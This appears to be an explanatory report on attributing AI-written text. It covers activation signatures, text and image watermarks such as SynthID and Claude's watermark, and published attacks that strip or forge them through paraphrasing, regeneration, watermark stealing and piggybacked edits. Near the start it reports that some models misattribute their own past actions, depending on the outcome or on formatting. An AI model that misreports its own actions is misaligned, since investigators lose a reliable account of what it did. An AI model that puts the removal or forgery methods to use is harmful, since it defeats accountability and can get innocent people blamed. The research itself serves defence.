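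The ability is inconsistent even in more capable models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences on everyday questions. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and raised no false alarms. On records of longer programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, but Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting differences also affected the answers. When an investigator asks an agent which actions it took, the answer may therefore depend more on how well the actions turned out, or how the record was formatted, than on who took them.

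None of this helps much with a text found months later, because the model reads it in a new conversation, with no activations left from when it was written. Someone who had kept the model and the whole original conversation could recreate those activations by running the conversation through the model again. But that person would already have a record of what the model wrote, which is far better evidence than the activations.

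### Planting a signature

Ardoin and colleagues propose a way to make authorship easier to read from activations long after the conversation has ended. While the model writes, they add a secret vector *v* to the activations *A* in a middle layer at every token:

*A* ← *A* + 5*v*

The vector *v* is random, and 99.7% of its entries are zero. It slightly changes which words the model chooses. To check a text later, an investigator feeds it into a copy of the model without the vector and looks for traces of *v* in the activations. The traces are detectable even though this copy receives only the text.

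The main test was to identify which of two copies of the same model, each with its own vector, had written a text of up to 512 tokens. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Detection method | Original text | After AI paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison with the two vectors | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| Classifier trained on the activations | 99.1% | 89.3% |

These figures are for a choice between two known candidates. In a real dispute the text might come from neither, and a classifier with only two answers would still pick one. Attribution also became harder as the researchers increased the number of signatures to 20, although it stayed well above chance. The signal was less reliable in smaller models. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 84% to 85% on a related measure, F1, with two signatures.

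The signature modestly reduced the models' quality. On a broad test of knowledge, the Llama models' scores fell by no more than 2%, and Ministral's by about 6%. Checking a text took about a fifth of the time needed to generate it.

False attribution is a greater concern. Anyone who learned the vector and the layer could sign text in the model's name. Even without a leak, AI paraphrasing made human text harder to distinguish from signed text, so someone who used AI to reword an essay might be falsely accused. Ardoin and colleagues have not tested the signature against attacks such as repeated translation.

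Ardoin and colleagues call this self-recognition, but it may not count as self-attribution, because the model that reads the text never has to judge whether it is the author. A person chooses the vector, keeps it secret, preserves a copy of the model, trains the classifier and runs the test. The same procedure would work with a model that could not answer questions. The argument for the name is that the signal depends on the model's own way of representing language. A detector built on Llama could not read signatures in text from Ministral.

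The signature is therefore better understood as a watermark, with the vector as its key. Checking it requires the same trust in whoever holds the key, as well as access to the model's activations, which many watermark detectors don't need. It is unlikely to make attribution independent of the provider, because a company that keeps its model private would have to run the test itself or give the model to an auditor.

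### Retired, updated and fine-tuned models

Asking a model whether it wrote a text assumes that the model being asked is the one that might have written it. But companies often replace their models, sometimes under the same product name, and the new model has different parameters. Its answer about an older model's text is therefore an assessment of another model's writing.

Models that share most of their training can still differ in how they respond to a text. Laubrock tested Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, at successive stages of post-training. The base model ranked an AI-written textbook summary above a human one about 62% of the time. This fell to about 49% after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. G. and Lindsey saw changes in the opposite direction in OLMo 3, whose developers have also released the intermediate versions. The base model showed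 essentially no extra certainty on its own text. After the first stage of post-training, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation, and later stages extended it to text elsewhere.

A detector trained to recognize a planted signature in one version of a model can also recognize it, less accurately, in text from a related version. Ardoin and colleagues trained a detector on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 0.99 out of 1 on answers to everyday questions. It scored 0.85 on text that the base version had written with the same pair of signatures, and 0.51, about chance, on text from Ministral. A provider that had lost the original model could perhaps use a close relative as a detector, but with a much higher error rate. The researchers suggest training detectors on several versions of a model to reduce these errors.

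Fine-tuning also complicates the definition of authorship. The DeepSeek model that Zhou and colleagues tested was a Qwen model with further training, so both companies had shaped its output. With the researchers' method, the DeepSeek model could tell its own text from the original Qwen's 86% of the time, while Qwen could tell its own text from DeepSeek's only 74% of the time. Whether the DeepSeek model's text should count as Qwen's, DeepSeek's or both depends on what the attribution is for. A security researcher looking for the source of a fault may care about the original model, while someone harmed by the text may care more about who changed the model and deployed it.

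To test an old text properly, an investigator would need the exact version of the model and the system prompt it ran under. For a planted signature, the investigator would also need the vector and preferably the trained classifier. A provider could archive all of these for its own products. Anyone can archive the published version of an open-weight model, but not a private variant that someone fine-tuned and later deleted.

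## How watermarks work and how reliably they are detected

A watermark affects only the sampling step, so providers can add it to an existing model without retraining. Some methods raise the probabilities of certain tokens, while others leave the probabilities alone and use a secret key to generate the randomness for choosing each token. A detector needs only the text, the key and the list of tokens the model uses, so a provider can still check for the watermark years after retiring the model. Looking for signs of authorship in a model's activations requires the exact model that may have written the text.

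### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that favours a different set of tokens at every step:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit.
2. Software feeds the secret key and the previous token into a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number.
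3. That number determines which tokens go on a "green list". The list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, which is often half. All other tokens are red.
4. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the logit of every green token, converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token at random.

The word "grey" may be green after one word and red after another, so the method doesn't favour any word throughout a text.

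The bonus has more effect when the model has several likely choices for the next token. A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by *e*², or about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the model gives each a probability of 50%. The bonus raises "overcast" to 88%. But if "overcast" starts at 1% and "grey" at 99%, the bonus raises "overcast" to only 7%, and the model still writes "grey" 93% of the time. An earlier, simpler version banned red tokens altogether. That made the watermark very easy to detect, but it could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" was red.

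To check a text, the detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts. If a text has *n* tokens and *G* of them are green, the score is

*z* = (*G* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count, which measures how much that count normally varies by chance.

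For example, if the green list holds half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has an expected count of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, *z* is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Only about 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

For a given share of green tokens, *z* grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65 of 100 tokens are green, the share is the same as in the example, but *z* is only 3, and about 1 in 740 unmarked texts would score at least that high. A text with 65% green tokens needs 178 tokens to reach a *z* of 4, while one with 55% needs 1,600.

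Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method by having OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, write about 500 continuations of news articles. With δ = 2, the continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens out of 200. At a threshold of *z* = 4, the detector caught 98.4% of them, with a theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. The texts it missed mostly had low entropy, often because the model was reproducing human writing it had memorised. The detector caught every text in the three quarters with the highest entropy, by the researchers' own measure.

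### Why the formula can understate false positives

The figure of 1 in 90,000 holds only if tokens are independent, like coin tosses, and in real writing they aren't. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human journalist who writes the full name 20 times will produce 20 green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each such pair only once.

Removing repeats may not be enough, because some phrases are common throughout a language and a key may favour them by chance. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* by trying 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). They kept the key whose scores on unmarked text were closest to what the theory predicts, then checked its false-positive rate on 1.5 million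 Wikipedia documents.

The *z*-score is also only an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that it leads to more false positives than the formula predicts. Even if every token were an independent coin toss, the exact chance of getting at least 130 green tokens out of 200 would be about 1 in 73,000, compared with the approximation's 1 in 90,000. That difference would hardly matter in a dispute over one essay, but an unlucky key or a repetitive text could cause a much larger one. A provider that wants to quote an error rate therefore needs to measure it on a large collection of human writing of the relevant kind.

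Still, these errors have a different cause from those of post-hoc detectors. A style-based detector can wrongly flag people who write plainly or predictably, and Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that such tools flag non-native English writers more often. A watermark detector looks for agreement with a key the writer has never seen, so this evidence doesn't directly apply to it, although a watermark may be easier to detect in some languages than in others.

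### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green-list method makes a model slightly more likely to choose words it would otherwise have passed over. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. Anthropic compares it to playing Monopoly with moves taken from the digits of pi instead of a die roll. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as before, but anyone who knows pi can check whether the moves match its digits.

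SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, applies this idea through a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the tournament with three rounds. The software combines the key with the previous four tokens to produce a random seed, a number that fixes the outcome of later random choices. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary three values, one for each round. Each of these "*g*-values" is either 0 or 1, with equal probability.

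The software then draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely token can be drawn several times, so the eight might be five copies of "overcast" and three of "grey". The software pairs them at random, and the candidate in each pair with the higher *g*-value for the first round advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners are paired in the second round and the remaining two in the third, with new *g*-values each time. The overall winner becomes the model's next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running a 30-round tournament would require more than a billion candidates for every token, but a faster calculation gives the same result.

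It may seem that a tournament must favour some words over others. In any one position it does, but over many positions the effects cancel out. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of *p* and "grey" a probability of 1 − *p*, and consider a single match. Both candidates are "overcast" with probability *p*², and then "overcast" is certain to win. The match is between the two different words with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Since the *g*-values are like coin tosses, "overcast" wins half of these mixed matches on average. Its overall chance of winning is

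*p*² + ½ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

This is exactly the probability the model gave it in the first place. Later rounds preserve the probability in the same way.

The key still has a detectable effect on word choice. If the two words are equally likely and the *g*-values in one position are 1 for "overcast" and 0 for "grey", then "overcast" is chosen 75% of the time. In another position the values may be reversed, so a reader sees an ordinary mixture of the two words. Someone with the key can detect that the choices agree with the *g*-values more often than chance would explain.

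The proof requires exactly two candidates in each match. With three, if the model were choosing between two tokens and gave one a 90% probability, that token would win only 88.2% of the time. Google calls this kind of setting "distortionary". It makes the watermark stronger but lowers the quality of the text somewhat.

If the same four tokens occur twice in a response, they produce the same seed, and the key pushes the next token in the same direction both times. SynthID-Text can prevent this by skipping the watermark at any position where it would happen, which extends the guarantee from one token to a whole response. But the guarantee doesn't cover a set of responses, so someone who asks the same question many times will get answers that are more alike than without the watermark.

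In its simplest form, the detector averages the *g*-values over all *n* tokens and all *m* rounds:

score = (1/*mn*) × Σ (*g*-values of the tokens in the text)

Unmarked text should score close to 0.5. In a single round between two equally likely words, the winner has a *g*-value of 1 in 62.5% of cases. If one word has a 99% probability, the figure is only 50.5%, a difference that would take a very long text to detect. Adding rounds helps up to a point, but each round leaves less choice for the next, so later rounds contribute less.

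### Google's test on live responses

Google tested whether the watermark affected the quality of responses before adopting it for its Gemini chatbot in 2024. It sent some users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared ratings for about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference. The watermark added 0.57% to the time a small model, Gemma 7B, took to produce each token.

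These results are good evidence that chatbot users won't notice the watermark, as the mathematics predicts for the setting Google used. But the 20 million ratings don't measure how often a detector would find the mark. Google also ran the comparison itself and published only overall figures.

### Detection rates on two open-weight models

In September 2026 Nemecek and colleagues measured quality and detection together. They applied Google's public code for SynthID-Text, in the setting that preserves the model's probabilities, to two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with the watermark, without it, and again without it using a different random seed, to show how much ordinary responses vary. The researchers did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

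The detection threshold was set so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the unmarked responses. The table also includes a ranking score, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen marked text higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Measurement | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
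| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Ranking score, full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Ranking score, full-length code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Programs that worked, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark had no measurable effect on prose quality. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, fell by 0.3% for both models. Changing only the random seed left perplexity unchanged for Gemma and raised it by 1.5% for Llama. An AI judge that compared answers with and without the watermark rated most pairs as ties and split the rest almost evenly.

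On code, the watermark made no clear difference to Gemma's success rate but reduced Llama's by 3.1 percentage points. That loss is small but probably real, since changing the seed had no similar effect. Detection was barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were exactly the same with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Most programs were also short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens.

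The detection rates for prose are far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported in 2023, even though their test allowed far fewer false positives. Their test differed in two important ways. It used the green-list method, which changes the model's probabilities and so allows a stronger mark. It also used OPT-1.3B, a small model without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Dathathri and colleagues say that such training can reduce entropy and that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token. Progress in AI may therefore make this kind of watermark harder to detect.

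Fernandez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used language models to watermark existing text while rephrasing it. Large models preserved the meaning better, but small and medium-sized ones could add stronger watermarks. Most methods did poorly on code, because a rephrased program still has to run correctly. Under ordinary sampling, Aaronson's older method offered a better balance of quality and detection than SynthID-Text, whereas Dathathri and colleagues had found SynthID-Text easier to detect. The best method may therefore depend on the task and settings.

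Better detectors could improve on the detection rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured. The team averaged the *g*-values directly, while Google's public code also includes a detector trained to weigh the evidence. Still, their results give reason not to assume that a detector will usually find a watermark in a few paragraphs.

### What a positive result is worth

A university could use these figures to work out how far to trust a positive result. Suppose it checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) each, and a watermarked model wrote 1,000 of them. At a detection rate of 57%, which lies between the two models' results, the detector flags 570 of those essays. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 90 of the other 9,000, so the watermarked model wrote about 86% of the 660 flagged essays.

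Now suppose the model wrote only 100 of the 10,000 essays. The detector flags 57 of them and 99 of the other 9,900, so almost two thirds of the flagged essays are not the model's work.

A negative result is also weak evidence. In the first case, the model wrote 430 of the 9,340 essays that the detector doesn't flag. A negative result therefore only lowers the chance that the model wrote a given essay from 10% to nearly 5%.

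The university could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more of the model's essays. Longer texts would help more because they provide more evidence at any threshold. A detector can also return "uncertain" in borderline cases, as Google's public version does. Students would then not face accusations based on marginal scores.

The false-positive rate might not be 1% in practice, because Nemecek and colleagues set their threshold using unmarked text from the same models, not students' essays. They also did not cover essays that a person had partly written or revised.

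### Claude's text watermark

Claude's watermark is Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says that the watermark won't make Claude use a word it would not otherwise have considered, and that internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability.

Models that Anthropic releases in the European Union on or after 2 August 2026 have the watermark from launch. Anthropic has also been adding it to older models, and its current list covers 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, both in Anthropic's own apps and programming tools and when customers use supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For an older model, an investigator also needs to know whether it wrote the text before or after Anthropic added the watermark.

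On six of the older models, a developer's settings can make the mark unreliable. The models are Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and the problem can arise when a developer changes any of three settings from its default:

- Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens.
- Top-k limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.
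- Top-p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability.

All three affect how much the key can influence the choice of token. With a top-k of 1, the software always takes the most likely token, so SynthID-Text cannot leave a watermark.

For every model, how reliably a watermark can be detected depends on the type of text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can have no effect there. When Claude proofreads an essay, it may choose only a handful of the words, possibly too few for the watermark to be detected. Code generally has a weaker watermark than prose, although Claude has more freedom in explanatory comments.

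Some of these gaps are reasonable. If Claude has only corrected a student's commas, the absence of a detectable watermark fairly reflects who wrote the essay. The gap for code is harder to justify, because Claude may have written an entire program that the detector cannot attribute to it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could also switch the watermark off below some entropy threshold, and that no provider has disclosed whether it does so or how much of its output this would affect.

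Anthropic has not published detection or false-positive rates for Claude, so the tests on Gemma and Llama are the closest public evidence. Claude models are larger, so the watermark key may have less influence on which words they produce, which would make detection harder. But Anthropic may use stronger settings or a better detector.

A detector for Claude's key also cannot detect another company's watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in an October update that the company was extending its marking work to text in the EU. Someone with an anonymous text may therefore have to check it against several companies' keys, and each check adds a chance of a false positive. If ten independent detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1%, at least one would flag a human-written text 9.6% of the time. An investigator who checks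 many keys therefore needs a stricter threshold for each.

### Image watermarks

Images have much more room for a watermark than text does. A text of 400 tokens contains at most 400 choices, and many of those have only one likely option. A small image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and software can change most of them slightly without a visible effect.

Google's SynthID for images uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). The encoder adds a faint pattern to a picture after it is generated, so Google can use the encoder with any image generator. The decoder later checks for that pattern without needing the original picture or the user's prompt.

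The pattern can also carry a message, called a payload. The version that Google offers to partner companies can store 136 bits, which could identify the model or service that produced an image. The public version of SynthID-Text has no payload, so its detector can report only a score for a particular key.

Gowal and colleagues tested the partners' version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as compression, cropping and colour changes, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks when the edits varied in strength, compared with 90.62% for the best competing method. It found 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe, and 98.06% in the hardest test, which combined several severe edits.

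Reading the payload is somewhat harder than detecting the watermark. The decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly under ordinary edits and 98.07% under the most severe ones, which means an average of about 0.6 and 2.6 wrong bits in a 136-bit message. A provider that wants to identify the source of an image would therefore need to add redundancy to the message so that software could correct the errors.

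These results are much better than any published for SynthID-Text, but they come from Google's own researchers and don't cover deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

Google had added its SynthID watermark to more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. By October the total was above 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Other companies also use SynthID, including OpenAI, which added it to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. Google's public checking tool, which Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, covers content from both Google and its partners. A SynthID mark alone therefore no longer shows that an image came from Google.

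This scale makes mistakes in the design difficult to correct. Google can update the decoder, but it cannot change the watermark in images that people have already downloaded and shared. Gowal and colleagues expect several versions of the watermark to be in circulation at once, and the decoder will have to recognise them all. If someone finds a weakness in an old version, the weakness will remain in every image that carries that version.

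## Removing and forging watermarks

Google tested its image watermark only against everyday edits. Someone who wants to hide where a text or picture came from can go beyond such edits, and someone who wants to blame a company for content it never produced can try to forge its watermark. Defending against both is difficult because a detector that still recognises heavily edited text is harder to evade, but it also lets a forger change more of what a genuine watermarked text says without losing the watermark.

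### How editing weakens a text watermark

In the earlier 200-token text, the detector found 130 green tokens, 30 more than expected by chance, for a *z* of 4.24. If someone rewrites the text and half of that surplus disappears, 115 green tokens remain and *z* falls to 15 / 7.07 = 2.12. About 1 in 60 unmarked texts would score that high, compared with 1 in 90,000 for the original score. A detector with a threshold of 4 would miss the rewritten text, as would one with a false-positive rate of 1%. Part of the watermark remains, however, and a longer text with the same share of green tokens would reach a *z* of 4 at about 710 tokens, four times the length required without the edit. Whether an edit prevents detection therefore also depends on the length of the text and the detector's threshold.

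The amount of rewriting needed to weaken a watermark depends on how many previous tokens it uses to score each token. The basic green-list method uses one, so replacing a token spoils the evidence at two positions, its own and the next. If someone replaces a share *q* of the tokens at random, about (1 − *q*)² of the surplus of green tokens survives, so halving the surplus requires changing about 29% of the tokens. SynthID-Text uses the previous four tokens, so each change affects five positions and about (1 − *q*)⁵ of the signal survives. Changing about 13% of the tokens halves it. Edits confined to one paragraph do less damage because the rest of the text keeps its full signal.

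Nemecek and colleagues report that in published tests, watermarks of this kind survive light editing and mixing with human writing, as long as enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing with a second model weakens them substantially, and translation removes them.

Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, measured how much edits weaken watermark detection in text from two open-weight models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral 7B. They made the same edits to 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts, then checked how much of the detector's advantage over guessing remained. For SynthID-Text, removing all the punctuation reduced that advantage by at most 3%, while the most damaging paraphrase reduced it by 66% on OPT and 68% on Mistral. If a detector had ranked every watermarked text above every unwatermarked one before the edits, a 66% loss would mean it ranked the watermarked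 text higher in only 67% of pairs.

Seven other changes, including synonyms, typos and translation into another language and back, each reduced detection of SynthID-Text by no more than 45%. Translating a text back probably restores some of the original wording, while a text left in the new language has almost none of its original tokens. These results may be optimistic for newer models, whose watermarks can be weak even before any edits. Carmona and colleagues' detector caught every unedited SynthID-Text sample from OPT, but Nemecek and colleagues' caught only 39% of 200-token texts from Gemma and Llama.

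In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best paraphrasing method removed SynthID-Text's mark from only 14% of samples, but a working detector would probably have missed more of the paraphrased texts than that. The study counted a mark as removed only if the score fell below 0.5, the average for unmarked text. By that standard, about half of all texts that never had a watermark would count as still marked. A working detector needs a higher threshold to avoid false accusations, and more paraphrased texts would probably fall below it.

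Removing a watermark also lowers the quality of the text. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five removal methods on six watermarks and three open-weight models. It measured how often each method removed the mark, and how often it did so with the text still getting an acceptable score from an automatic judge. The table shows results for two of the methods on web text with a green-list watermark. One edits only the passages most likely to carry the mark, and the other uses a language model to rewrite everything.

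| Model | Targeted edits: mark removed | Removed with acceptable quality | Full rewrite: mark removed | Removed with acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 42% | 67% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 74% | 88% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 44% | 82% | 78% |

The quality figures are shares of all outputs, while the removal figures cover only texts that the detector had caught beforehand, so lost quality does not account for the whole gap between them. Even when quality was taken into account, the full rewrite had the highest average success for all six watermarks, and its lead was widest on SynthID-Text. Removal therefore takes little technical skill. However, a user who has a commercial chatbot rewrite the text may only replace one watermark with another, because the second model chooses the new words and may watermark them.

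Nobody outside Anthropic and Google has measured watermark removal on text from Claude or Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues explain that this would require access to the companies' own detectors, preferably with scores rather than yes-or-no answers. After Anthropic announced its watermark, a tool that supposedly removed it received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

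### Removing watermarks from images

Attackers can also remove image watermarks. In a regeneration attack, a second AI model reconstructs the picture and tends to leave out the faint pattern that carries the watermark. UnMarker, an attack published in 2025, instead alters the picture's mix of coarse and fine patterns.

Cao, Li and colleagues (*MarkNull*, 2026) compared these attacks with a new one of their own, which changes a compressed version of the picture to weaken its statistical connection to the random noise an image generator starts from. They tested nine published watermarks on 100 images each. Eight of the watermarks carry a message, so for those they measured the share of its bits that a decoder could still read correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing. They also ran the attacks on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and used the Gemini app to check for SynthID.

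| Attack | Bits read correctly, eight published watermarks | SynthID removed | Picture quality after the attack on SynthID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | – | – |
| Regeneration, compression model | 80.2% | 0 of 20 | 4.07 |
| Regeneration, diffusion model | 78.8% | 20 of 20 | 3.66 |
| UnMarker | 91.8% | 20 of 20 | 2.86 |
| Cao and colleagues' attack | 53.1% | 20 of 20 | 3.87 |

The quality score combines several measures, and higher is better. Eight of the nine attacks on SynthID removed it from every picture. The ninth failed, which shows that Gemini could still recognise the mark in reconstructed pictures. However, in a sample of only 20 pictures, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no survivors even if about 14% of marked pictures could survive an attack.

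Google's detection rate of 99.98% is compatible with these results, since it covers ordinary edits rather than attacks. UnMarker's poor results on the published watermarks should be treated with more caution, because the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method. They also report that UnMarker took more than 700 seconds per picture, while a faster version of their own attack took half a second. If that holds up, the computing time an attack needs will not protect image watermarks for long.

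Some attacks only appear to succeed. When Cao and colleagues tested watermarked video, one attack left 17% of the bits correct, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so flipping every bit would have recovered about 83% of the message. The researchers also propose checking pictures for traces left by watermark removal. This might show that someone had tampered with a picture, but not which system had made it.

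Knowing how a watermark works helps an attacker even without the key. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) concludes this from recent benchmarks, including "Erasing the Invisible", a removal challenge at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The paper's own experiments show that adding a second watermark to a picture can erase the first. An attacker who does this can then plausibly but falsely claim to have made the picture.

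### The argument that every watermark is removable

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better design cannot solve the removal problem. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without seriously damaging the output. They then prove that strong watermarks are impossible if four premises hold:

1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning how well an output answers the original request.
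2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality.
3. A long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and eventually its result no longer depends on where it began.
4. The detector rarely flags unmarked outputs, so most good answers must count as unmarked.

The attacker starts with the watermarked output and repeatedly makes small changes, rejecting any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the output is still a good answer but retains no trace of the original. Because the attacker never uses the key, the result matches the key no more often than any other good answer would, so the detector flags such outputs at roughly its false-positive rate.

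The simplest version of the theorem assumes the third premise only for answers of at least median quality, so it covers about half of the possible starting points. With a false-positive rate of 10%, this version guarantees success about 45% of the time. If the premise holds for nearly all answers, the guaranteed success rate rises towards 90%.

The premise about judging quality is plausible because checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and an attacker could ask the watermarked model for a rating. The premise about small changes fails for a question with only one acceptable answer, but such an answer cannot carry a watermark either. The third premise is the hardest to verify. Some good answers may be unreachable through small changes, and the theorem does not show that the number of steps is manageable for every kind of text.

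Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that watermarks can often be removed with little loss of quality. They used a much weaker model to alter 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B that carried one of three watermarks. For the green-list method, the average detection score, *z*, fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These averages cover only successful attacks, so they may understate the loss of quality. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked original in all 40 comparisons with text that the weaker model wrote alone, so the attack had not simply replaced the original with the weaker model's own writing.

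The proof requires the attacked output to be as good as the original, but the meaning can change. Such an attack is enough for a student who needs any essay that would earn the same grade. It is less useful to someone spreading a particular false accusation, who has to keep the accusation while changing the words.

The theorem also does not show that ordinary users will remove watermarks. Zhang and colleagues expect weaker watermarks to remain useful for tracing copied text, keeping AI output out of training data and making cheating less convenient. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer unchanged leaves the whole mark intact. However, a missing mark can never rule out that a determined person used the system. The theorem does not apply to forgery, in which the attacker must create agreement with a secret key rather than destroy it.

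### Putting a company's mark on someone else's text

Forging a watermark harms accountability more than removing one, because the wrong party gets blamed. Once people know watermarks can be forged, a company can also dismiss a genuine one as fake.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that forging green-list watermarks is practical. An attacker with enough marked text can learn which words the key favours without seeing the key, and can use the same knowledge to remove the mark.

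Carmona and colleagues repeated that attack using 5,000 to 12,000 marked texts and tried two other kinds of forgery. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 5%, so a detector accepting about 5% of forgeries means the forger learned almost nothing. The table shows the most successful forgery and the most damaging edit for each watermark, with OPT first and Mistral second.

| Watermark | What determines the favoured tokens | Forgeries accepted | Detector's advantage lost to editing |
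|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, the list is fixed | 100%, 100% | 15%, 18% |
| Green list, short context | The previous token | 94%, 90% | 37%, 41% |
| Green list, longer context | Several previous tokens | 5%, 7% | 93%, 80% |
| SynthID-Text | Several previous tokens | 6%, 9% | 66%, 68% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33%, 56% | 53%, 60% |

A fixed list survives editing because changing one word doesn't affect any other, but the forger sees the same preferences repeatedly. With a longer context, the same combination of tokens rarely recurs, so the forger can learn little, but each edit destroys more of the signal. Carmona and colleagues designed KeyedLex to limit both problems. It is still poor evidence in a serious dispute, since its detector accepted between a third and just over half of the best forgeries.

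For accountability, SynthID-Text's weakness to removal is less serious than a weakness to forgery would be, because nobody is accused because a mark is missing. But its resistance to forgery may not hold in every setting. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes work by Pang and colleagues showing that attackers can forge watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities if they can query a detector that scores each sentence. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports critical vulnerabilities in six text watermarks, using an attack that needs neither the key nor the detector. Carmona and colleagues also tested the public version of SynthID-Text, not the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

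Some forged texts would pass a watermark detector but be too poorly written to fool a reader. In Li and colleagues' tests on the green-list method, 98% to 100% of one forger's texts passed the detector, but only 47% to 64% both passed and were of acceptable quality. That forger also needed the model's token probabilities, which a company can withhold.

A simpler attack, which Pang and colleagues call piggybacking, inserts false or harmful statements into a genuine marked text instead of imitating the watermark. Suppose someone changes five tokens in the 200-token example, perhaps adding "not" to a medical recommendation. With a key that depends on one previous token, the changes affect about ten positions and reduce the green-token count by 1.5 on average, so *z* falls only from 4.24 to about 4.03. The detector still attributes the text to the model, although the text's most important statement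 now comes from someone else. Any watermark that survives light editing is vulnerable to this attack.

*TANGO* (2026) lists several defences, including a statistical test by Gloaguen and colleagues for forgeries made by learning the watermark from marked text. The test looks for patterns that this imitation leaves behind. It would not help with a piggybacked text, because nearly all of the watermark there is genuine.

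### Watermarks with a signature inside

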